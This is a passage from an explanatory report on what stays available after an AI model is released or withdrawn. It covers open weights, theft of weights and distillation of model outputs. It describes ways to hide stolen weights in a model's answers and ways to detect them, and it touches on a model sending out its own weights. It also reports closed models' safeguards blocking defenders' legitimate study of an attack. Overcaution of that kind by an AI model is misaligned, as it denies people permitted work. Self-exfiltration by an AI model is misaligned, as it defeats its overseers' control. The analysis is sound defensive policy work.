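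A developer can retest a hosted model whenever a new technique appears and restrict it if the results are bad. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits before an open release, in which testers get the weights and retrain the model to try to bring out the worst it can do. This is a much better test than asking the model questions, but testers can only use the techniques that exist at the time.

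### Who can run the copies

Few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, but Lambert and Brand find that about three quarters of downloads are of much smaller models, with fewer than 10 billion weights.

Yet people can rent hardware by the hour. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 64 of them cost $192 an hour, so somebody who needs one set of dangerous instructions and an evening of follow-up questions might pay less than $1,000. A group that wants to run 100 such systems day and night for a month, to attack thousands of companies at once, would pay almost $14 million. A model's size is therefore a much greater obstacle to large campaigns than to a person who needs only a few good answers. Big models also circulate more widely than one would expect from their hardware needs. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026.

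Many people who use open models never download them and instead send requests to a company that runs them. That company can refuse their requests. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many such companies. In Lambert and Brand's data from OpenRouter, MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, went from nothing to 27.2% of open-model traffic within about a month of its release in December 2025. Its downloads on Hugging Face showed no similar surge. If the hosting companies had dropped the model, most of those users would have lost access to it, at least until they found another host.

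### Models that people stop using

Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4% in January 2025. By August, its recorded share was zero because no Llama model was among the ten most used. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for the top ten each month. Meta's share of new derivatives also fell, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers who withdraw a harmful model publish a safer replacement, so that people who only want a good model will switch. People who want the old model for what made it harmful have no reason to switch. Old models can stay available long after better ones appear. On Hugging Face, ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* offers a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a warning that the model dates from 2022 and is several major generations behind. However, newer models can also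 make an old one less harmful. A model that finds software flaws, for example, becomes less dangerous once defenders have used better models to find and fix the same flaws.

### Hugging Face as a chokepoint

If most people get open models from one website, whoever controls it can make a model much harder to find. In September 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a hub for open models, for $12.93 billion, and the deal should close in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to every developer's models and would not require Nvidia's chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*, the Justice Department has asked how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors, since it might give Nvidia control of a key distribution point. Huang resigned in November 2026. Mint's *What would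 Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by promising to keep fighting for open models.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks governments could use this chokepoint. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these. He is replying to the journalist Tony Peng, who holds that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

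MacCarthy is right that a ban would deter ordinary companies and casual users, who make up most of a model's users. But he overstates its reach by writing as if hubs and American clouds were the only ways to get a model. Anyone who saved the file before the ban would still have it, and people abroad could use foreign hubs and hosts. He acknowledges the foreign alternatives and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation against a narrow set of shared dangers. Without that cooperation, a ban would probably delay an inexperienced person trying to get the model, but would barely delay a foreign intelligence service.

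### Leaving knowledge out before release

A developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, but it can try to limit the harm beforehand by removing documents on a dangerous subject, such as work on making viruses more harmful, from the training data. People who wanted the model to have that knowledge would then have to teach it from scratch, instead of unlocking something it had already learned.

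The UK AI Security Institute worked with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, to test filtering harmful material out of training data. The filtered models resisted harmful retraining more than ten times better than models with defences added after training, and lost little general performance. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

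Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering made no useful difference to gpt-oss, possibly because of how the developers carried it out. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which are habits rather than knowledge. Computer security is the hardest case, because a model that cannot recognise an exploitable flaw cannot help anyone repair it. For Heron, filtering would remove the main selling point along with the danger. A user who already has the missing documents can also paste them into the model's input and ask for help with them.

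### The argument over open weights

In July 2026 Huang shared a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. Its signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition. They argue that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

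After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face's staff tried to study the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Fable. The models' safeguards blocked this work as if it were an attack, so the staff used open models. Closed developers can give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but this helps only defenders who arranged access before the emergency.

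AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that they cannot reduce by less burdensome means. It accepts that open models may be impossible to withdraw once somebody finds a dangerous ability in them, but weighs this against the harm of making everyone rent their most important tools, which they can neither inspect nor control, from a few companies. It also argues that a model's own safeguards are only one defence among many, since banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials.

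The suspension of Fable 5 ten months later strengthened the argument about dependence. Legion's engineers lost their main tool in an evening, which could not have happened with a model running on the company's own machines. Published weights appeal to such a customer in large part because they cannot be recalled.

The same commentary's August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages has held up less well. CBS News has since reported Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is a company's account of its own product, and use that "could support" development falls far short of producing a weapon. But Anthropic discovered the misuse because it could see the requests, and it then banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had run an open model on their own machines,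 its developer would not have seen the requests. Harm from open image models is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was "at least as likely". Both sides are also defending their businesses, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that people need to run open ones.

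MacCarthy takes a position between them. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but objects that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave them out. He thinks open models should face the same tests as closed ones, and that the government should ban any model that fails. AI Frontiers would also accept independent testing before release if necessary, with the results going to government institutes, so the two mainly disagree about what to do when the results are uncertain. AI Frontiers would let the developer publish unless the evidence of danger is strong. That rule is workable for a hosted model, because a government can order its withdrawal if stronger evidence turns up later. With open weights, that evidence may arrive after release, when only the banks, suppliers and software companies can still act on it.

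## Theft of weights once a model is in service

A developer that never publishes its weights can still have them stolen. After a theft, it can shut down its own service as quickly as before, but it cannot withdraw the thief's working copy. Putting a model into service makes theft harder to prevent.

### What service adds to a model's exposure

Suppose that Heron's weights fill one terabyte. While the company trains Heron, the file stays in one data centre, apart from backups, and 40 engineers can access it. After the release, two million people send it questions. One group of chips can't handle that many, so the company loads the weights onto 200 groups in 12 data centres, five of which belong to cloud partners.

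A thief needs only one of those copies, and some sites are probably less secure than others. In a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a company's main defences. The cloud partners employ technicians whom Heron's maker did not choose, and the maker itself needs more staff with access to the servers so that repairs can be made at any hour. Few of these people need to read the weights, though, so a company can put the file behind an interface that runs the model but does not let anyone copy the weights.

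A company can train a model on a network with no outside connection, but to serve the public, its servers have to accept messages from the internet and send replies. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in this constant stream of outgoing data. The company also has to send a complete copy of the weights to each new site it opens, so its security team cannot treat every large transfer as a theft.

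### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a company's weights, in nine categories. Four concern everyday computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing somebody's login, defeating the system that checks logins, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or stray signals, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and exploiting people, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy on the staff.

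RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, or if enough of its experts vouched for it. The evidence comes from attacks on digital systems of every kind, so it shows that the methods work but not that anybody has used them against an AI company. The length of the list matters because strong protection in one category, such as excellent encryption, does nothing against attacks in another, such as a spy on the staff.

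RAND also divides attacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection a company needs against the class with the same number. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels roughly as follows:

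| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for any easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A system at one of the first four levels will probably stop the attackers listed, but at SL5 this is only plausible.

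The experts scored how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. They judged eight of the 38 vectors infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that is safe from criminals may still be open to a foreign intelligence service. They agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They assumed an average technology company with ordinary security, so their scores are a poor guide to how a company that has spent heavily on security would fare.

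### What SL5 would require

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for the highest security level, SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is designed to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

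Under the draft, the company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay there in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and running only software that the company has tested and approved. Any work that needs the weights directly, including training and answering questions, would happen in these enclaves. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave. The company would use encrypted disks to move larger amounts, such as a full copy of the model.

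The buildings would meet parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Staff would go through five grades of vetting, and two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights. The chips would protect the model even from the computers they are plugged into.

Some of this is beyond what companies can do today. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips fall short, and they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between sites against a state.

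The draft prohibits external connections, so a developer that followed it fully could not offer the protected model to the public through a website. It is meant mainly for companies that use AI to do much of their own research in-house. Later versions may include a safe way to connect customers, but for now a developer would have to choose between meeting SL5 and selling access to the same model.

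### Limits on outgoing data

A company can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves a site. If only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief who depends on that connection cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the break-in was. The shortest possible theft takes

days = size of the file / data that may leave per day

Suppose Heron's answers come to 4 gigabytes of text a day and the company sets the limit there. Copying out the one-terabyte file would then take 1,000 / 4 = 250 days, or a little over eight months. If open-weight models keep to the pace described earlier, the thief could download an equivalent model before the theft was complete. Theft at that speed would hardly be worthwhile unless Heron stayed ahead for much longer than usual.

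Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, because an intruder who controls the servers could switch off a limit set in software. They concede that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the servers have to send.

A daily limit on outgoing data protects the weights much less at real traffic levels, because the limit must be high enough to let the model's normal output through. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, companies that serve models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. If 400 gigabytes of that is outgoing text, a limit that allows it would also let a thief copy out a 1,000-gigabyte weight file in two and a half days. A service that generates video would need a far higher limit. Limits at separate sites also add up. If ten sites each allow 4 gigabytes a day, a thief with access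 to all of them could take 40 gigabytes a day and finish in 25 days.

Compressing the answers lets a company lower the limit on outgoing data without cutting off its customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use a small language model on both sides of the boundary to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the predictions, which is very little when the predictions are good. The receiver, outside the boundary, rebuilds the text and passes it to the user.

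The baseline was a simple code that uses about 17 bits per token, roughly half the space plain English text takes up. Small models tuned to particular topics losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to about 9% of that baseline. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression reduced competition mathematics to about 3%. The user then receives the shorter version, which matters much more for a letter of condolence than for a proof.

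A thief can also compress the weights. They are harder to compress than text, but storing them at lower precision can halve the file size, with some loss of quality. The table combines these effects for Heron, using invented traffic figures.

| Situation | Data leaving per day | Days to move the file |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 4 GB | 4 GB | 250 |
| Limit of 4 GB, thief halves the file | 4 GB | 125 |
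| Limit of 4 GB at each of ten sites | 40 GB | 25 |
| 400 GB of plain text | 400 GB | 2.5 |
| The same text, compressed without loss | 17 GB | 59 |
| The same text, shortened and then compressed | 5.7 GB | about 175 |

These are minimum times, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for customers, and somebody would notice. Using a tenth of it would be less conspicuous but would take ten times as long.

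The most extreme method in the compression paper lets only ten bits leave the boundary per problem. A small model outside the boundary, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and puts ten yes-or-no questions about it to the larger Claude Opus, which replies with one bit each. Depending on the test, Haiku then fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus had got right. Much of that gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it fixed 23% with Opus's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. Customers who pay for the large model would not accept this as a substitute, but it might suit a model too dangerous to offer in any other way.

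### Detecting weights hidden in answers

A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the theft, but a company would also want to detect it. The simplest filters look for answers that are full of numbers or read oddly. A skilled thief can disguise the data as ordinary prose, so the method in the 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues instead checks whether the model wrote the answer.

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the model should make almost the same choices again if given the same question and seed. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change a choice, so the method estimates how likely each token would be if the machines differed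 only in rounding, and flags the unlikely ones.

An intruder who hides data in a model's answers can stay undetected only by changing tokens on which honest machines might also have disagreed, and these carry very little information. With a Qwen model of about 30 billion weights, the share of traffic that could carry hidden data fell below 0.5%. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. For Heron, which sends out 400 gigabytes a day, 0.5% is 2 gigabytes, so the theft would take 500 days.

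Running the check costs less than producing the answer, because the trusted server can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. The check also detects ordinary faults in the service, so a company has a reason to run it even if it doubts that anyone is stealing the weights.

The check is less certain to work at full scale, because the researchers tested it on models of 3 to 30 billion weights, far smaller than the largest published ones. They give the rate of false alarms as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to whole answers, Heron's five million answers a day would produce 50,000 false alarms at the higher rate and 500 at the lower, and a security team could investigate only the smaller number. The trusted server also needs the weights to repeat the calculation, so the company has one more copy to protect. The check covers only data hidden in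 answers, so it would not stop someone from stealing a backup or an engineer from walking out with a disk.

### How little the public knows about thefts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Reuters. In 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from Mistral, and both were leaked by people who had been given the file, not through a break-in.

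A lack of public reports is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that skilled intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

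In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, about Chinese espionage, and set a deadline of 20 May for replies. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how the companies vet and monitor staff with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals can reach the weights. *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* (盧, 2026), the fullest account of the letters, adds that they asked whether each company was confident it could stop state-backed thieves and, if not, what it would need, and whether it would tell the government if a model tried to send out its own weights. Representative Ro Khanna sent further letters on the subject on 30 September 2026. Members of Congress probably have no routine way to get this information, since they have to ask for it by letter.

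Public reports about individual companies concern their general security more than their weights. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to five people familiar with the matter, staff had warned that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about the company's technology fairly easily. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No court has ruled on the charge, and the article does not mention stolen weights. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August.

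Competition helps explain why security might lag. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company also has less reason to pay for protection when other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared four remedies after studying seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It rated standards enforced by law highest for security and compliance, but also most burdensome for companies. It rated self-regulation with voluntary government help lowest for security and compliance, and among the least burdensome. These ratings are judgements by analogy, since nobody has tried the stricter options on AI companies. All three stricter options would require developers to report incidents,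 so an overseer would at least learn of the thefts that companies detect.

### A stolen copy compared with a published one

When a developer publishes weights, anyone can get them, and the release is public knowledge. A theft usually gives the weights to one group, which has good reasons to keep the theft secret. If the developer found out, it could warn software makers to look for the flaws that the model is good at finding, and it could close the route the thief had used.

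If Heron is stolen and then withdrawn, residual access is 1 for the thief and perhaps close to 0 for everyone else, which a single figure would not show. The withdrawal may leave the thief better off than before, because the defenders who used Heron have lost it, whereas a published model remains available to both sides. If somebody had stolen the weights behind Claude Mythos 5 before 12 June 2026, the suspension would have taken the model away from the security teams in Project Glasswing but not from the thief.

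The thief would also escape safeguards that run outside the model, such as the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5. In 2024 RAND named only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power, which a thief can rent, and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from them.

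The developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights any more than a published one. It has a slightly better chance of containing a stolen copy if it notices the theft early and the police can reach the thief. An employee with a copy on a disk at home might be caught before passing it on. A foreign intelligence service will not return the weights, and it may decide to publish them or lose them to another thief.

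### Models stolen before release

Thieves can also steal unreleased models, so some of this risk exists whatever the developer decides. An unreleased model may even be the better target. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from internal research, and they designed their standard mainly for models used this way. Researchers improving a model also tend to need freer access to it than engineers running a finished one.

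Release still increases the risk of theft. A company can isolate an internal model as strictly as it likes, but once it serves the model to the public, it has to place copies at more sites, trust its partners' staff and let a large volume of data out every day. Release also shows thieves what the model can do, so they can judge whether it is worth stealing.

The method of adding up rates from the first section can separate the two parts. Suppose that a theft of Heron has a rate of 0.10 a year while the model stays in-house and 0.25 once it is in service. With a constant rate, the chance of at least one theft over a period is

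chance = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

where e is about 2.718. Over the three months from March to the end of May, that gives about 2.5% for an unreleased Heron and 6.1% for a released one. Release therefore accounts for 3.6 percentage points, more than half of the total. A developer with poor internal security would find that release adds a smaller share, because a thief could already get in easily.

Withdrawing a model removes only the extra exposure that release created, and only from that point on. If Heron's maker shuts down the service on 1 June and deletes the copies at its partners' sites, the rate drops back to 0.10. The company still has its own copy, which a thief could steal, and there is still a 6% chance that somebody has already stolen one.

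## Copying a model's abilities from its outputs

A rival can copy some of Heron's skill at finding security flaws without breaking into anything, by asking Heron many questions and training its own model on the answers. The vetting and sealed networks described in the previous section don't protect against this, because a hosted service has to send answers to its users.

### From questions to a trained student

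Engineers call the model that gives the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". The student has to be fairly capable already, so Heron's rival would start with a model it trained itself or an open one it downloaded.

The rival begins by choosing tasks. It might gather 500,000 fragments of code, some with flaws that their owners have since fixed. It sends them to Heron through many accounts and asks for the flaw, an explanation and a corrected version. It then discards the bad answers, which software can do much of by running the corrected code and checking whether the old attack still works. If 300,000 answers survive, the rival trains the student to produce them. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study of open-model downloads discussed earlier, argues in *How distillation is used today* that finding good tasks is now often the hardest part.

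A model trained on another model's outputs learns more when they include the reasoning behind each answer. Many current models reason at length before they answer, but developers usually hide that reasoning from customers, partly to prevent copying. Lambert thinks answers without it are very hard to train on, so distillers try to extract it. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes several ways to do this. A distiller can ask the model to show each step, to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning that the distiller supplies, or to explain in full how it would grade an answer. Students and researchers make the same requests for ordinary reasons, which makes distillers hard to identify.

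### Learning from probabilities or from text

If the student's engineers can see the probabilities from which the teacher chooses each token, they can train the student to match them. For one position in the text, the student's error, or loss, is

loss = −Σ p_teacher(w) × ln p_student(w)

where the sum runs over every token w that the models can choose (whole words, in the example that follows). Suppose Heron has written "the flaw is in the" and gives "parser" a probability of 0.6, "buffer" 0.3 and "login" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss is 1.40. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it, and it bottoms out at 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal Heron's.

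Engineers often flatten the probabilities first, by dividing the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, Heron's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The student then learns more from the words to which Heron gave lower probabilities.

Heron's customers see only the word it chose. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that distillation in the strict sense is therefore impossible through an ordinary API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what companies do instead. The loss shrinks to a single term:

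loss = −ln p_student(chosen word)

If Heron wrote "parser", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The student learns to favour "parser" but doesn't learn that "buffer" was a plausible second choice. If the rival could sample this word 100 times, it would get "parser" about 60 times, "buffer" 30 and "login" 10, and the average loss would again be 1.40. Text can therefore convey the same information as the probabilities, but it takes many more samples, and a distiller would rather pay for answers to new questions than repeat an old one.

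### The teacher as grader

A strong model can also help by marking the student's own work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely:

push on an attempt ∝ score − average score

If Heron scores four attempts at an audit 9, 6, 4 and 1, the average is 5. Training pushes the student towards the first attempt and away from the last with a strength of 4, the distance of each score from the average. The middle two are only 1 point from the average, so they have little effect.

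A simple grader can check arithmetic. But when a whole program is converted into another programming language, only a very capable model can judge whether every feature was preserved, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. Lambert still doubts that graders matter much for copying frontier models. He calls them messy, says they don't improve results much, and thinks nobody could afford to use a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 as a grader.

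### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides the traffic as follows:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a checklist, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
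| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by software agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by software agents |

DeepSeek, the best-known of the companies, sent less than 1% of the traffic. It tried to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning by asking Claude to imagine and write out the thinking behind a finished answer. MiniMax sent more than three quarters of the traffic, and Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

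Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The traffic averaged about 690 exchanges per account across all 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs in the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the records. It is also harder to show what a company did with the replies than to show who sent the requests. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared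 the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. This suggests the replies were used for training, but it is weaker evidence than finding them in a training set.

### The US government's charges and the Chinese replies

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with US developers, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, considered these steps reasonable but said they would not stop anyone. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations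 "pure slander".

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed which American models each had used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 models, including Fable 5.

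The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction.

DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the teacher models SecureWorld lists for them include Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out later. At most, some of the GPT-4 variants on the list could have been used to train the original models, so the rest must concern later updates. This weakens one of the agencies' strongest arguments, that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 is misleading because it leaves out distilled data, since only data collected before V3 was finished could count toward that figure.

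Embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The fullest Chinese answer, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accuses the Americans of a double standard. Stanford and Berkeley researchers also built models using the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained on pirated books. The essay also cites Cursor, an American company that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example is weaker, because Moonshot had published the weights for others to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. The charge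 of hypocrisy has some merit, but it doesn't refute the claim that the campaigns took place.

### What a harvest costs

Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges. If Claude's replies averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, then

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens, and 32,000 × $25 = $800,000

Lambert assumes much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, because a coding agent reads and writes a lot. The total is then 150 to 400 billion tokens, or $3.75 million to $10 million at the same price. The actual cost would be lower, since text sent to a model usually costs less than text it writes, and the resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

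Even $10 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to train, but it buys only data. The distiller still needs a capable student model, chips to train it and engineers who can use the data. Including the price of distilled data would not raise DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure much, since twenty billion tokens would have added $500,000, or about 9%. The agencies' main objection is that the price of an answer doesn't include a share of the research behind it.

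### What a short release yields

The amount a distiller can collect is

tokens = accounts × exchanges per account per day × tokens per exchange × days

The calculation assumes 20,000 accounts, the size of the reseller's network, and 2,000 tokens per exchange. It allows one day for the distiller to redirect its traffic, as MiniMax did. At 20 exchanges a day, an account would reach Anthropic's average of 690 exchanges in about five weeks. The second row assumes the distiller is trying to finish quickly.

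| Exchanges per account per day | Release of 3 days | 30 days | 92 days (Heron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 73 billion |
| 100 | 8 billion tokens | 116 billion | 364 billion |

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. A fast distiller could therefore collect a useful set within three days, and a slow one would need less than a week. Either would need its tasks ready beforehand, but a company that has already been distilling an older model can send the same tasks again.

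After collecting a model's answers, a laboratory still needs time to use them, as the case of Kimi K3 illustrates. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of them because of Anthropic's suspension. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3 at all, because a first round of training on another model's answers is followed by a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning. Both accounts can be true if Moonshot collected the answers but had little time to use them, in which case it could still train its next model on them.

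### What withdrawal leaves behind

When Heron's maker shuts the service down, the rival can no longer collect answers, use Heron as a grader, or go back to it with the tasks that the student keeps getting wrong. How much this hurts the rival depends on how far along it is.

The rival keeps everything it has saved. At roughly four bytes per token, 32 billion tokens take up about 128 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The rival can use the same answers to train every later student, although they will become less useful as better teachers appear. If it saved Heron's grades, it can also train a grader on them. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek's small batch of grading requests may have served a similar purpose.

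The rival also keeps the student model. Training spreads the influence of Heron's answers across billions of the student's weights, so nobody can simply remove that influence, even under a court order. If the rival publishes the weights, they spread in the way the third section described, and other laboratories can train on the student's answers without using Heron. Just Security's article on the US response, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, warns that extracted abilities are already passing between Chinese laboratories through open releases, which measures against particular companies cannot easily stop.

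Anthropic stresses that students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because the distiller chooses which answers to train on and has no reason to include refusals, and the classifiers that screen requests to a hosted model stay on its servers. However, a student cannot learn directly from an answer that the teacher refused to give. If Heron's filters blocked every request for working attack code, a student that had learned from Heron to find flaws would have to learn to exploit them some other way. Filters that work while the model is in service therefore continue to protect people after it is withdrawn.

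### How much ability passes over

Early results suggested that training on a model's answers copies its style more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the imitators' replies about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the imitators barely improved on tests of knowledge and skill outside the range of their training examples. Increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens made almost no difference.

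DeepSeek's own experiment came out very differently. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models on answers from R1, and Epoch AI compares R1's scores with those of its Qwen students:

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
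| Student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

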